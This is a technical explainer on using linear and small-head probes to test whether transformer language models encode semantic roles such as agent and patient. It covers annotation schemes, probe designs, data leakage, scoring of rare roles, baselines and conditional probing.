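# Linear and small-head probes for semantic roles in transformer language models: how they work and what their accuracy shows

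## Semantic roles, activations and probes

A semantic role, or thematic role, is the part a participant plays in the event a verb describes. In "the tiger punched the panther", the tiger is the agent, because it performs the action, and the panther is the patient, because the action happens to it. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each word as it processes text. If the probe can distinguish agents from patients, the activations carry some information that separates them.

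Work of this kind grew quickly between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Early targets included semantic roles, syntactic categories and sentence length. Semantic roles matter because much of language understanding depends on them. For example, someone who reads that Company A acquired Company B can answer "Was Company B acquired?" because Company B has the same role in both sentences, even though it is the object of the first and the subject of the second.

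### Agents, patients and subjects

The word that names an event is its predicate, usually a verb, and the phrases that name the participants are its arguments. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2023) defines the agent as the volitional causer of an event and the theme as the participant the event most directly affects. "Theme" and "patient" overlap heavily, so this report uses "patient" for both. Linguists have never agreed on one list of roles, but most lists have about a dozen, including instrument, source and goal. Even "agent" is hard to define strictly. Agents tend to be animate and sentient and to act on purpose, but a given agent may lack some of these properties, so some researchers rate each property separately.

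The grammatical subject is a different thing from the agent, though the two are easy to confuse. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, separate them with one verb and two animals:

| Sentence | Subject | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | tiger | tiger | panther |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | panther | tiger | panther |
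| The panther punched the tiger. | panther | panther | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | tiger | panther | tiger |

The top two rows describe one event and the bottom two describe its reverse. The subject is the first noun in all four rows. It is the agent in the active sentences and the patient in the passive ones, where the agent comes after "by". Guessing that the first noun is the agent would therefore be right half the time. Knowing which words occur is not enough either, because the two active sentences contain the same words, and so do the two passive ones. To identify the agent in all four rows, a reader has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

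These sentences are reversible, meaning that either animal could plausibly have thrown the punch. Many sentences in ordinary text are not reversible. In "the ball was kicked by the boy", a reader can identify the agent by common sense, without relying on grammar. Denning and colleagues argue that collections of natural text therefore probably contain few hard cases, and that a system could assign many of the roles in them by shortcut.

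Active sentences, like passives, can have a subject that is not the agent. In "the window broke" the subject is the patient and the sentence names no agent, and in "the rock broke the window" the subject is an instrument.

### Two ways of labelling roles

Training a probe requires sentences in which people have marked the roles. Much of this data comes from PropBank, a body of newspaper text described in *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005). PropBank avoids the dispute over role lists by numbering the core roles of each verb separately. For "kick", ARG0 is the kicker, ARG1 is the thing kicked and ARG2 is the instrument, by default the foot. Across verbs, ARG0 is generally the most agent-like argument and ARG1 the most patient-like. Separate ARGM labels mark time (ARGM-TMP), place (ARGM-LOC), manner (ARGM-MNR) and other circumstances that can attach to any verb.

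The argument numbers reflect semantic role rather than position in the sentence. In "an amendment offered by Rep. Peter DeFazio", the amendment is ARG1 and the congressman is ARG0, as they would be in the active voice. The higher numbers are less consistent across verbs. ARG2 is an instrument for "kick" but the source of the thing accepted for "accept", so a probe that predicts ARG2 across many verbs is predicting a somewhat mixed set of roles.

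Question-and-answer annotation, or QA-SRL, identifies roles with questions instead of role names. *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) introduced the method. Annotators were given a sentence and one of its verbs, and wrote simple questions containing that verb, each answered by a phrase from the sentence. For example, for a sentence in which the Dublin team UCD finished a championship, the question "Who finished something?" has the answer "UCD".

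QA-SRL is attractive because it makes annotation cheaper: annotators needed no training in linguistics and only five pages of instructions, while PropBank's guide runs to 89. FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*, later collected over 250,000 question-answer pairs for more than 64,000 sentences. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, have since extended the method to Hebrew, Russian and French, mostly by machine translation.

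He and colleagues compared the two schemes by writing question-answer pairs for 1,241 sentences that already had PropBank labels. The pairs recovered about 90% of the core arguments, but only 64% of the times, places, manners and other circumstances. The question word alone is an imperfect guide to the role. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019) gives "who" as the word corresponding to the agent, and in the comparison by He and colleagues, about four in five "who" questions matched ARG0 and most of the rest matched ARG1. The role depends on the whole question, including whether its verb is active or passive. In an example from Davidov and colleagues, a sentence about a police shooting yields both "Who shot someone?" and "Who was shot?".

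### Tokens, layers and activations

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. A series of layers then revises these vectors. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still probe often, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers each. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

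The embedding alone doesn't encode a word's role in a sentence. As Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) point out in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, "dog" gets the same embedding in "the dog bit the child" as in "the child bit the dog". The model's layers must then add to this vector any information that distinguishes the biter from the bitten.

Each layer makes two additions to the vector. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h for the activations that enter the layer, they are:

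h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, and it consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query of the token it is updating with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. If a head gives "tiger" a large weight when it updates "punched", then much of what it adds to the activation of "punched" comes from "tiger".

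Some attention heads appear to follow semantic roles closely. Denning and colleagues found a head in BERT that gave more attention weight from the verb to the agent than to the patient in most of the sentence structures they tried, whatever the grammatical positions of the two. They also trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences assigned the same roles or opposite ones, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier reached 79% accuracy using this head's attention weights, but accuracy mostly stayed below 60% using whole-sentence activations from BERT and three other models. Low accuracy from activations therefore does not mean that the model lacks role information.

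BERT is bidirectional, so each token can draw on every other token in the sentence. GPT-2, Llama 2 and most of their successors run from left to right, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, which limits what a probe can find. For example, "the tiger punched the panther" and "the tiger was punched by the panther" are identical up to and including the word "tiger", so in a left-to-right model "tiger" has the same activations in both sentences at every layer. A probe that uses only those activations must give the same answer for both sentences, and adding layers to the model or using a more complex probe would not change this. Since the tiger is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second, at least one answer must be wrong.

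A left-to-right model can only represent an early noun's semantic role after it reaches the verb form that reveals the construction. Denning and colleagues therefore took their sentence activations from the full stop in the left-to-right models they tested. A low probe score at an early noun may reflect the researcher's choice of position more than what the model computed.

### The linear probe

In its simplest form a probe takes a single activation h and computes

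softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each role and one column for each number in the activation, and b contains one constant for each role. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each role a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to make the probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen.

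When a probe distinguishes only two roles, with w₁ and b₁ belonging to the agent and w₂ and b₂ to the patient, it predicts "agent" whenever (w₁ − w₂)·h + (b₁ − b₂) is greater than zero. The prediction therefore depends only on how far the activation h lies along one direction, w₁ − w₂. For GPT-2 Small, such a probe has 1,538 parameters, while the model has roughly 117 million. The probe is deliberately small because one with more capacity, such as one with a hidden layer, can pick up more complicated patterns but makes it harder to tell whether the role was already in the activation or the probe computed it.

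The language model stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the probe is trained. Otherwise, training on role labels would also teach the model about roles, and a good score would be little evidence of what it encoded beforehand. The word "frozen" is sometimes used loosely. In Griffiths and Musolesi's main experiment, the layers are frozen but the token embeddings are still trained, because the input contains a separator token that did not have that function in the model's earlier training.

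### What a high score might mean

Suppose a probe on a frozen model labels agents and patients with high accuracy. Someone might take the result to support any of these four claims:

1. The role is decodable from the activations.
2. The model's training put it there.
3. What the probe has found is a code for the role, and not for something that usually goes with it, such as being the subject or the first noun.
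4. The model uses this information to produce its output.

The score directly supports only decodability, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict the role from the activations. Barez and colleagues also caution against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

To test how much pretraining contributed, Griffiths and Musolesi compared pretrained transformers with randomly initialized ones of the same design, training the same small set of parameters in both. They scored the overlap between predicted and correct answers to QA-SRL questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For their largest model, the pretrained version scored 44.7 and the random one 26.1. Much of that gap depended on the trainable embeddings. When they trained only the separator's embedding and the output layer, the scores were 31.6 and 28.0, and in the two smallest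 models the gap was indistinguishable from zero. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that it is hard to pass task information through one trainable token in such a shallow network. That may be right, but the evidence for the smallest models is still weaker than the comparison of 44.7 with 26.1 suggests.

Whether a probe's accuracy shows that it detects the role itself depends on the test sentences. If nine clauses in ten were active and transitive, and the rest passive, a probe that had only learned to detect subjects would label 90% of the agents correctly. Adding more passives would lower that probe's accuracy, but other simple rules could still succeed. For example, "the first noun is the agent, unless the sentence contains 'by'" gives the right answer for all four tiger sentences. Denning and colleagues raise this problem and address it by building sentences in twelve structures, including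 awkward ones such as "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man", so that no single rule of this kind would work for all of them.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. An activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still detect it. To test for use, researchers have to change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. For example, they could replace the part of the vector that the probe relies on with the corresponding part from the sentence with the animals swapped, then check whether the model now names the other animal as the one that threw the punch.

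## Building a role probe

A role probe learns from pairs of words with a label attached. "The tiger punched the panther" provides two such pairs: "punched" and "tiger" with the label ARG0, and "punched" and "panther" with the label ARG1. Going from pairs like these to a trained probe takes six steps:

1. Choose the labels, such as the full PropBank set or only ARG0 and ARG1.
2. Run every sentence through the frozen model and save the activations.
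3. Pick the tokens and the layer whose activations the probe will receive.
4. Combine those activations into one input per pair.
5. Train the probe on most of the pairs, checking it on a validation set to decide when to stop.
6. Score it on a test set that played no part in training.

### Choosing the token and the layer

Annotators label words but models process tokens, so the researcher first has to match tokens to words. A model might split "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples", which gives two activations for one word. Conia and Navigli (2022), in *Probing for Predicate Argument Structures in Pretrained Language Models*, average the activations of a verb's tokens. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoid the problem by writing texts in which every participant's name is a single token.

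The choice of token matters most in left-to-right models, where the activations at an early noun cannot reflect anything that comes after it. The texts by Diego-Simón and colleagues describe who follows or helps whom in a group of people ("The pilot follows the teacher") and end with a question that lists everyone again. The probe uses activations from this final list, where those at each name can reflect the full text. The list also keeps the distances between names the same from text to text. In the descriptions, the names of people who interact tend to appear close together, and a probe could use that closeness as a cue.

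These activations follow a prompt instructing the model to work out the relations, so they might contain more role information than the model would compute from the description alone. However, dropping the prompt lowered the scores only modestly.

Researchers either train a separate probe on each layer or let a single probe learn a weighted average of all layers. With separate probes, they should choose the layer by its validation score, because the highest test score among 32 layers is partly due to luck. Conia and Navigli found that a learned average beat the top four layers by 0.2 to 0.8 points when predicting which roles a verb has.

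### Why a role needs two inputs

A word has a role only in relation to a predicate. In "the tiger punched, and was punched by, the panther", the tiger is the agent of the first "punched" and the patient of the second. A probe that receives only the activation of "tiger" has to give the same answer for both verbs.

The simplest way to supply both words is concatenation, which places the predicate's activation h_p and the argument's activation h_a end to end. A linear probe on this input gives role r the score

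s_r = u_r·h_p + v_r·h_a + b_r

The predicate and the argument each add their own amount to the score, and neither can change the effect of the other. This makes the sentence above impossible to label correctly. Let D be the agent score minus the patient score, so that the probe answers "agent" when D is positive, and let p₁ and p₂ be the two occurrences of "punched". The correct labels require D(p₁, tiger) and D(p₂, panther) to be positive, and D(p₁, panther) and D(p₂, tiger) to be negative. But

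D(p₁, tiger) + D(p₂, panther) = D(p₁, panther) + D(p₂, tiger)

because each side adds up the same contributions from two verbs and two nouns. A positive total cannot equal a negative one, so the probe must get at least one pair wrong, whatever the activations contain. Sentences like this are rare. In a simple clause the noun has only one verb, and a linear probe can do well if the noun's activation already reflects its role.

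A bilinear probe removes the restriction by multiplying the two activations together:

s_r = h_pᵀ U_r h_a + b_r

The matrix U_r has one weight for every pairing of a number in h_p with a number in h_a, so the same noun can raise the agent score when paired with one verb and lower it when paired with another. Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, built this kind of probe by removing the nonlinear layers from a standard parser that scores pairs of words. They call the probe linear, but its score is linear in each activation only when the other is held fixed.

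Some probes use only one activation. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained a small network to tell subjects from objects from the noun's activation. This suits their question of how far the noun's own activation comes to reflect its place in the clause. Conia and Navigli used only the verb's activation to predict the set of roles that appear with it. Their probe should predict "ARG0 and ARG1" for both "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger", so a high score would not show that the model distinguishes the two events.

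Another option is to probe a single activation from the end of the sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained three linear probes on the activation at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Each probe is assigned the subject, verb or object and predicts the word that fills it. The test is demanding in one respect, since a single vector has to encode both participants and which is which. But every sentence is active and the subject is always the agent, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the activation encodes grammatical subject or semantic agent.

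### The edge-probing design

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known role probe in *What Do You Learn from Context?* They called their method edge probing because it treats each annotation as a labelled edge between two spans of text. In their example, the predicate span is "eat", the argument span is "strawberry ice cream" and the correct label is ARG1. The probe receives both spans from the human annotation.

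**Mixing the layers.** For each token i, the probe computes a weighted sum of the token's embedding h₀ and its activations at layers 1 to L:

e_i = γ(s₀h₀,ᵢ + s₁h₁,ᵢ + … + s_L h_L,ᵢ)

The probe learns the weights s and the overall scale γ along with its other parameters. Tenney and colleagues also tried concatenating the embedding with the top layer's activation, which worked less well.

A learned linear projection, consisting of a matrix and a bias, reduces each mixed vector to 256 numbers. The predicate and the argument have separate matrices, so the probe can extract different information from each.

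**Attention pooling.** The span "strawberry ice cream" has at least three token vectors, but the probe takes only one as input. Attention pooling combines them by scoring each token in the span, turning the scores into weights with a softmax, and taking the weighted sum of the vectors. It uses only tokens inside the span, so anything the probe picks up about the rest of the sentence must come from those tokens' activations.

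The probe joins the two span vectors and passes them through a two-layer network that scores each label. A sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then turns each score into a probability.

Tenney and colleagues chose sigmoids so that the probe would estimate each label independently and they could analyse labels one at a time. The probe can therefore assign a span two roles or none. Role labelling more often uses a softmax, which forces the probabilities to sum to one.

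They trained it on about 599,000 predicate-argument pairs, with 66 possible labels, from OntoNotes, a collection of annotated text. They used batches of 32 predicates and checked the validation score every 1,000 steps, halving the learning rate after five checks without improvement and stopping after twenty. The suite was still in use in 2025, when *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* included all eight of its tasks, including semantic roles.

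### What the supplied spans leave out

Conia and Navigli divide role labelling into four steps: finding the predicates, choosing the sense of each one, finding its arguments, and labelling the arguments. Edge probing tests only the last step. The probe is given the spans, so it doesn't have to identify "strawberry ice cream" as an argument of "eat" or find where the phrase begins and ends, and every pair of spans it is given has a relation. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that find the spans themselves.

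The probe by Wu and colleagues has no such help. For every pair of words in a sentence, it must decide whether a relation exists and, if so, which of 59 labels applies. Its F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong and missing labels, was 70.7 on a frozen RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. A full parser that could also change RoBERTa's weights scored 94.2. The probe got every relation right in 3.1% of sentences, compared with 48.5% for the full parser. Wu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not make semantic structure easy to extract. However, some of the gap may come from the full parser's nonlinear layers, which the probe lacked.

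Griffiths and Musolesi reverse the arrangement: they supply the role and leave the probe to find the phrase. Griffiths and Musolesi give the model a question such as "Who took a walk?", followed by the sentence. Two learned vectors then score every token as a possible start or end of the answer:

start scores = H w_start

end scores = H w_end

Here H contains one activation per token. If each activation has 768 numbers, the two vectors have only 1,536 parameters in total. The question has to come first because these models process text from left to right.

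The same two vectors serve every role, so the model's own layers must match the question to the right phrase. A low score could therefore mean that the model handles questions badly, even if it represents the roles well. The overlap score also measures something different from an edge-probing score, which is based on labels.

Probes can also use attention weights as input. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) combined BERT's attention weights with ordinary word vectors to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, and matched about 77% of the annotated links. For semantic roles, Denning and colleagues represented each sentence with ten weights from one attention head, which measure attention among the verb and the nouns. Such a probe has little opportunity to memorize vocabulary, because the weights do not identify the words. The method is harder to apply to left-to-right models,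 where words cannot attend to later words.

### Counting parameters

How much a probe can memorize depends partly on its number of parameters. The table compares five possible probes for choosing among six core roles using activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2. The low-rank bilinear probe reduces each activation to 32 numbers before multiplying them. The last two columns divide each probe's parameter count by the size of two training sets, the 411,000 core-role pairs in the data of Tenney and colleagues and the 1,728 nouns that Papadimitriou and colleagues used.

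| Probe | Calculation | Parameters | Per example (411,000) | Per example (1,728) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, argument only | 6 × 4,096 + 6 | 24,582 | 0.06 | 14 |
| Linear, concatenated | 6 × 8,192 + 6 | 49,158 | 0.12 | 28 |
| Bilinear, rank 32 | 2 × 32 × 4,096 + 6 × 32² + 6 | 268,294 | 0.65 | 155 |
| One hidden layer of 64 units, concatenated | 8,192 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 6 + 6 | 524,742 | 1.3 | 304 |
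| Bilinear, full | 6 × 4,096² + 6 | 100,663,302 | 245 | 58,000 |

The full bilinear probe has no hidden layer, but it is by far the largest, with almost 200 times as many parameters as the small network. Reducing the activations to 32 numbers first makes the bilinear probe smaller than the small network.

Even the plain linear probe is large relative to the smaller training set. A linear probe on activations of d numbers can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as d + 1 examples, unless the activations happen to line up in an unusual way. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it could therefore label all 1,728 training nouns perfectly even if the labels were random, so only its accuracy on new examples could show whether it had found a pattern.

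A probe can have many parameters without memorizing its training data. The probe by Diego-Simón and colleagues has about 2.1 million parameters by default, because it reduces activations of 4,096 numbers to 512. They trained it on 600 descriptions of 30 small groups, and it still worked on groups it had not seen. A version that kept about 32 numbers did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the extra capacity went unused. Control tasks measure memorization more directly than parameter counts do.

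The test set also has to be large enough, particularly when comparing two probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot study how many more examples a researcher needs to tell two set-ups apart.

### Leaks between training and test data

A test set is informative only if the probe cannot succeed on it by recalling the training set. Researchers usually split the examples at random, but *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) points out that this often leaves very similar items in both sets. To measure this overlap, it proposes finding the closest training item for each test item and averaging the similarities. In role probing, the two sets can share argument words, verbs or sentence templates.

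Argument words leak because some nouns nearly always have the same role. If "chef" is usually an agent in the training data, a probe can label it correctly in new sentences without using the context. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes earlier work in which probes predicted even a random feature of words with high accuracy, as long as the same words occurred in training and testing. The remedy is to divide the vocabulary into training and test words first, then assign sentences to each set based on the words they contain.

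Diego-Simón and colleagues tested their probe on names that were not in its training data, and the scores fell much further than with new wordings of the relations. The probe might have relied on the particular names in its training data. But there were only 13 of them, which may be too few to learn a direction that works for names in general.

Verbs shared between the training and test sets matter because PropBank defines its numbered roles separately for each verb. A probe that has seen "accept" many times can learn that the ARG2 of "accept" is a source, but this will not help with a new verb. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) addresses a similar problem by reserving phrases with unique verbs for the test set. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter split by dictionary form, so if "body" and "leg" occur in training, "bodies" and "legs"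 cannot occur in testing either.

Strict separation discards every verb-noun pair that has one word in the training set and the other in the test set. If 80% of verbs and 80% of nouns go to training, and all of them are equally common and combine freely, then 64% of the pairs remain for training, 4% remain for testing, and 32% are discarded.

Leakage through sentence templates is the easiest kind to overlook. Zhang and McCoy built all their sentences from one pattern, "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. That allows 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences, and they trained on 23,717 (80%) of them. The remaining sentences test whether the probes can handle new combinations of familiar words in a familiar order, which is a much weaker test than handling new constructions. Denning and colleagues instead trained on ten of their twelve sentence structures and tested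 on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of held-out structures.

Leaks can also make a score too low. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect texts that contradict a model's stored knowledge. The examples came in nearly identical pairs, one with a contradiction and one without. A random split often put one text in the training set and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and rose to 56% when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split. The same could happen with "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger", so reversed pairs should also stay together.

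### Scoring rare roles

Most role probes report F1. For a single role, let TP be the number of arguments the probe correctly gives that role, FP the number it wrongly gives it, and FN the number it misses. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each role, so every role counts equally. Micro-averaged F1 is calculated once from the total TP, FP and FN across all roles, so common roles have the most influence.

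Roles are very unevenly distributed. In the question-and-answer data of Griffiths and Musolesi, 55.8% of the answers are themes (patients), 20.8% agents, 8.2% times, 5.6% locations and 9.6% everything else. Given 1,000 such arguments, a probe that labeled all 558 patients and 208 agents correctly but called the other 234 arguments patients would have a micro-averaged F1 of 76.6%. Its F1 would be 82.7% for patients, 100% for agents and zero for the other three groups, so its macro average would be only 36.5%. A probe with sigmoid outputs could leave those 234 arguments unlabeled, which would raise the micro average to 86.7% even though the probe never identified a time or a location.

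A probe can probably score fairly well overall by favouring common roles. When Conia and Navigli predicted which roles a verb has, a linear probe on a BERT model with random weights reached a micro-averaged F1 of 72.8. They suspect that it had learned to favour ARG0 and ARG1, since most verbs have at least one of the two. An overall score can also fail to show changes in a rare role. When Griffiths and Musolesi disabled neurons associated with time in their largest model, F1 on time answers fell by 4.9 points, while overall F1 rose by 1.0. These figures come from a single run with low scores throughout, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence of what disabling those neurons does.

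Scoring each role separately solves only part of this problem, because hard sentences can also be rare within a role. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a probe distinguishing subjects from objects had high average accuracy at every layer of BERT. That average mostly reflected nouns in their expected places, like the chef and the onion in "the chef chopped the onion". For nouns in unexpected places, such as the onion in "the onion chopped the chef", the probe became accurate only after the middle layers.

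## What simpler inputs already predict

On BERT-large, the 24-layer version of BERT, the edge probe built by Tenney and colleagues labelled semantic roles with an F1 of 92.3. When they gave the probe only BERT's embeddings, which are the same in every sentence, it still scored 76.5. Words alone are a good guide to many roles. Given "chef", "chopped" and "onion", most people could guess who chopped what. To find out what a model's layers add, researchers compare the probe with one that receives a simpler input, usually one of these four:

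| Baseline | What the probe receives | Explanation that a higher score on the model's activations rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The embeddings of the predicate and the argument | The words themselves give the role away |
| Neighbouring words | The same embeddings, plus those of a few words on each side | Nearby cues such as "by" or "was" give the role away |
| Random weights | Activations from a model of the same design with untrained layers | Any network that mixes the words of a sentence together would do as well |
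| Text only | Counts of words or letter sequences, with no language model | A simple classifier could find the answer in the wording |

The lexical baseline is stronger than it may sound, partly because an argument is often a whole phrase. In "the boy slept in the park", the probe receives "in" along with "the park", which narrows the choice of role. BERT also learned its embeddings during pretraining, so the embedding of "chef" may already reflect that chefs usually do things rather than have things done to them.

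### The role scores of 2019

Tenney and colleagues probed several models, and the table gives F1 scores for two of them, BERT-large and ELMo. ELMo is a 2018 model that processes each sentence in both directions using recurrent layers instead of attention. The last two rows are for proto-roles, which are separate properties of a participant, such as whether it was aware of the event.

| Labels | ELMo, lexical | ELMo, full | BERT-large, lexical | BERT-large, full |
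|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Core roles | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other roles (time, place and so on) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Proto-roles, newspaper text | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, web text | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.6 | 84.1 |

BERT-large's lexical baseline scores about the same on core and non-core roles, but context adds 18.3 points for core roles and 10.0 for non-core roles. Tenney and colleagues attributed the difference to the close connection between core roles and syntax. Context helped less with labels such as purpose and cause, which depend more on meaning. From this and similar results on other tasks, the researchers concluded that these models had learned more about syntax than about semantics from pretraining.

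The proto-role scores fit that conclusion but are weaker evidence for it. The probe had at most 7,600 training examples for proto-roles, compared with 411,000 for core roles, so it may have had too little data. The proto-role scores also have a margin of error of about one point either way, as large as ELMo's gain on the web text.

Gains are hard to compare between models because each model has its own embeddings. On core roles, the probe's score for GPT (the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2) rose from 65.1 with its embeddings to 92.0, a gain of 26.9 points. The score for the 12-layer version of BERT rose from 74.9 to 93.6, a gain of 18.7. GPT gained more because it started lower, but it still finished below BERT, so ranking the two models by gain would give the wrong order for how well a probe can read roles from them.

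### Nearby words and random layers

A higher score than the lexical baseline shows that context helps, but the useful context might be only a word or two away. To test this, Tenney and colleagues took ELMo's lexical baseline and added a convolutional layer, which combines each word's embedding with those of its neighbours. On average across their tasks, including one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and including two closed 79%.

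On core roles, they report that the two-word window captured 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance. They probably mean 80 to 90% of the gain from context, since the lexical baseline alone reaches 79% of ELMo's score. If so, the window scored about 89 to 91 F1, against 92.6 for the full model.

A window of two words on each side of the noun is enough to label all four tiger sentences correctly, although a probe given only the words or only their order fails on them. In "The panther was punched by the tiger", the two words before "tiger" are "by the" and the two words after "panther" are "was punched". In the active version, "punched" comes straight after "tiger" and two words before "panther". The window fails when the noun and its verb are too far apart. In "The tiger that the keepers had raised since birth punched the panther", the window around "tiger" does not include "punched".

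Longer sentences of this kind should therefore be a better test of a model's layers. Tenney and colleagues measured the effect of distance for grammatical dependencies, though not for roles. Full ELMo lost only 7 F1 points from adjacent words to words eight apart, while the window baselines fell rapidly. The window baselines also left a larger gap on non-core roles and proto-roles, and Tenney and colleagues suggest that ELMo's small gains there come largely from distant words.

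Tenney et al. (2019) used random weights to check how much of ELMo's gain over the lexical baseline came from training. They kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced every weight above them with random orthonormal matrices, which roughly rotate a vector without stretching it. Averaged over the tasks, the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the gain, and the random layers for less than 30%.

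Random layers can help because they mix each word's vector with those of the words around it. The mixing is random but the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn to recover some of the neighbouring words. In the comparison, training the layers contributed most of the gain on average, but there is no separate figure for roles. The comparison also understates what pretraining as a whole contributed, because the embeddings used with the random layers were already trained.

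### Classifiers on the text alone

Text-only baselines do not use the language model, so they are the same whichever model a researcher probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes one closely matched to a probe that detects unsafe prompts. Both are logistic regressions, with the same split between training and test data. In one version, the baseline receives word counts instead of activations, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts. Other versions count pairs of adjacent words or sequences of three to five characters, and one uses only the length of the prompt. The version with character sequences scored highest and became the baseline for the main comparison.

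Trying several baselines is good practice, since a weak one makes any probe look impressive. Even a strong probe sometimes does worse than a good baseline. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) describes probes that identify what kind of step a model is taking as it reasons in writing. The probes beat the best text-only classifier overall, but the classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because models tend to introduce those steps with stock phrases.

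Tenney and colleagues added an unordered list of the sentence's words to their lexical baseline. On a task involving relations such as cause and effect, this recovered more than 70% of the gain from full ELMo, since a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. On semantic roles it recovered only a small fraction, as expected, because "the tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" contain the same words. Counting adjacent word pairs would distinguish the two sentences, since "tiger punched" occurs in only one of them, but learning that pair would not help a classifier with "the lion punched the bear."

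A text-only baseline is most useful on examples where the wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with deceptive surface cues, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60.5% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text-only baselines. Reversible sentences could provide a similar test for semantic roles, especially ones such as "the onion chopped the chef", where the words alone suggest the wrong answer.

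### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can be misleading when the two succeed on different examples. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on embeddings gives every word its most common part of speech and is right 75% of the time. If an activation encoded only the words whose part of speech is not their usual one, a probe on it would be right 25% of the time. The difference of −50 points would make the activation look useless, although it holds exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

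The same could happen with roles. A layer might encode that the chef is the patient in "the onion chopped the chef" but encode no role for the chef in sentences where the chef is the agent, as usual. A probe on that layer alone could then do worse than the lexical baseline.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the probe both inputs. If B is the baseline input, h is the activation and Perf is the score on test data, the two methods are:

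baselined probing = Perf(h) − Perf(B)

conditional probing = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

The brackets mean that two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros keep the two inputs the same length. In Hewitt's example, the probe with both inputs labels every word correctly, so the conditional score is 100 − 75 = 25 points.

Hewitt and colleagues connect this to a measure called V-information, where V is the set of probes that the researcher allows, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given an input R, is the lowest average loss that any allowed probe f can achieve:

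H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | R)

Conditional probing estimates how far this uncertainty falls when the probe receives h as well as B:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

In ordinary information theory, which has no restriction to V, processing a sentence can never add information about it, so no activation could be more informative than the sentence itself. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable version. But a model can make information easier to extract, and V-information measures how much a given kind of probe can extract.

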